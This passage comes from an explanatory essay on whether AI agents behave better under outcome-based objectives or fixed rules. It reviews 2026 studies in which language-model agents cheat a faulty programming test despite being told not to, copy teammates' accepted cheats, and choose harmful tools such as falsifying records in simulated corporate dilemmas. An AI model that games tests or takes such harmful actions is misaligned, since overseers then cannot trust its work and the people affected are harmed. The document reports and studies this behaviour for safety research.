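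A model can also exploit a measure after its training ends. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, all models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass the tests or write special code for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

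The table shows results for the model used in most of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record of teammates' work | 6% (4 of 68) |
| A sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% (30 of 68) |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

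The agents that saw the sentence about acceptance worked alone, while those with the empty record worked in teams. This difference probably does not explain the result, because only 7% of lone agents cheated without the sentence. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of what caused the copying than the agents' written reasoning, which may omit the real cause.

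Better checking did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed work also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a faulty test does not lead every model to cheat.

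These results are an argument against using "passes the visible tests" as the outcome. A machine that maximised this outcome would cheat without making any error in its calculations. If the designers gave a high utility to reporting a broken test and a low one to code that works only on the test inputs, the same decision rule would lead the machine to report the test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would make the measure harder to exploit.

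The objection applies to fixed rules as well as outcome-based ones. Every agent had a fixed rule against cheating, and many broke it. Fixed rules can also have loopholes. For example, a ban on editing the test files would not stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test inputs. The experiments also did not test expected utility, since the agents did not have to calculate anything before choosing.

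A weaker version does apply to any rule that picks the highest score, because that score is often partly error. Suppose a planner compares options that are all equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score is too high by about 1.5 on average with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. A wider search finds more errors in the designer's measure as well as more good actions. Constraints can help by removing known exploits before the search begins.

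### Outcome-based instructions compared with fixed rules

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of instruction by placing language-model agents in 16 simulated dilemmas in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding. In one, an agent had discovered a data theft, and reporting it would endanger its company's $1.2 billion contract. Each agent had three legitimate tools and three harmful ones. The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the agent ended it with a harmful action, such as falsifying records.

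The outcome-based instruction was to seek the greatest net benefit, "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement". The fixed-rule instruction required strict compliance regardless of outcomes. According to the paper's appendix, the model used for this comparison was Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers ran it under two kinds of feedback.

| Ethical instruction | Misaligned runs when harmful actions drew warnings | Misaligned runs when the simulator blocked harmful actions |
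|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Outcome-based | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Fixed rules | 65.6% | 71.9% |

The outcome-based instruction was much worse than fixed rules in one experiment and better in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict feedback makes breaking the rules look disadvantageous, while weak feedback lets an agent justify it by the greater good. That is plausible, but the results also differed when the settings matched: with blocking and no ethical instruction, the misalignment rate was 64.1% in one experiment and 79.7% in the other. Some unexplained difference between the experiments may therefore account for part of the reversal.

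Both instructions differed from the decision rules discussed earlier. The outcome-based instruction supplied no utilities or probabilities and explicitly permitted bending rules. The fixed-rule instruction left all six tools available and competed with another instruction to put the company's interests first. The agent broke the rules in about two thirds or more of the runs. In a mixed design, the harness would block calls to the harmful tools regardless of what the model wrote.

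Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used training instead of instructions. They started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests, and trained copies of it on answers that another model had revised to fit a written set of principles. Each copy's principles were based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics or obedience to humans.

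The consequentialist and deontological models were about equally safe when the safety training examples covered many types of harmful request. When the examples covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest of the four across harmful requests in general. But when the researchers left misinformation out of the examples, the consequentialist model was worse than the deontological model at refusing to spread it.

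The principles did carry over to the models' stated beliefs. Consequentialist training made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, even when the training examples covered only one type of harm. A user could therefore find it easier to predict which moral views the model would endorse than which harmful requests it would refuse. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should test how well each set of principles carries over to unfamiliar cases before choosing one.

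Neither study gave a language model an explicit sum to maximise. *Moral Rebel Agents* compared such a sum with a fixed rule in identical scenarios, but its rescue planners were not language models. When hazard zones added no time, the rule-following planner completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues and the utilitarian one 63.3%, but the rule-following planner never went out of its way to help anyone else.
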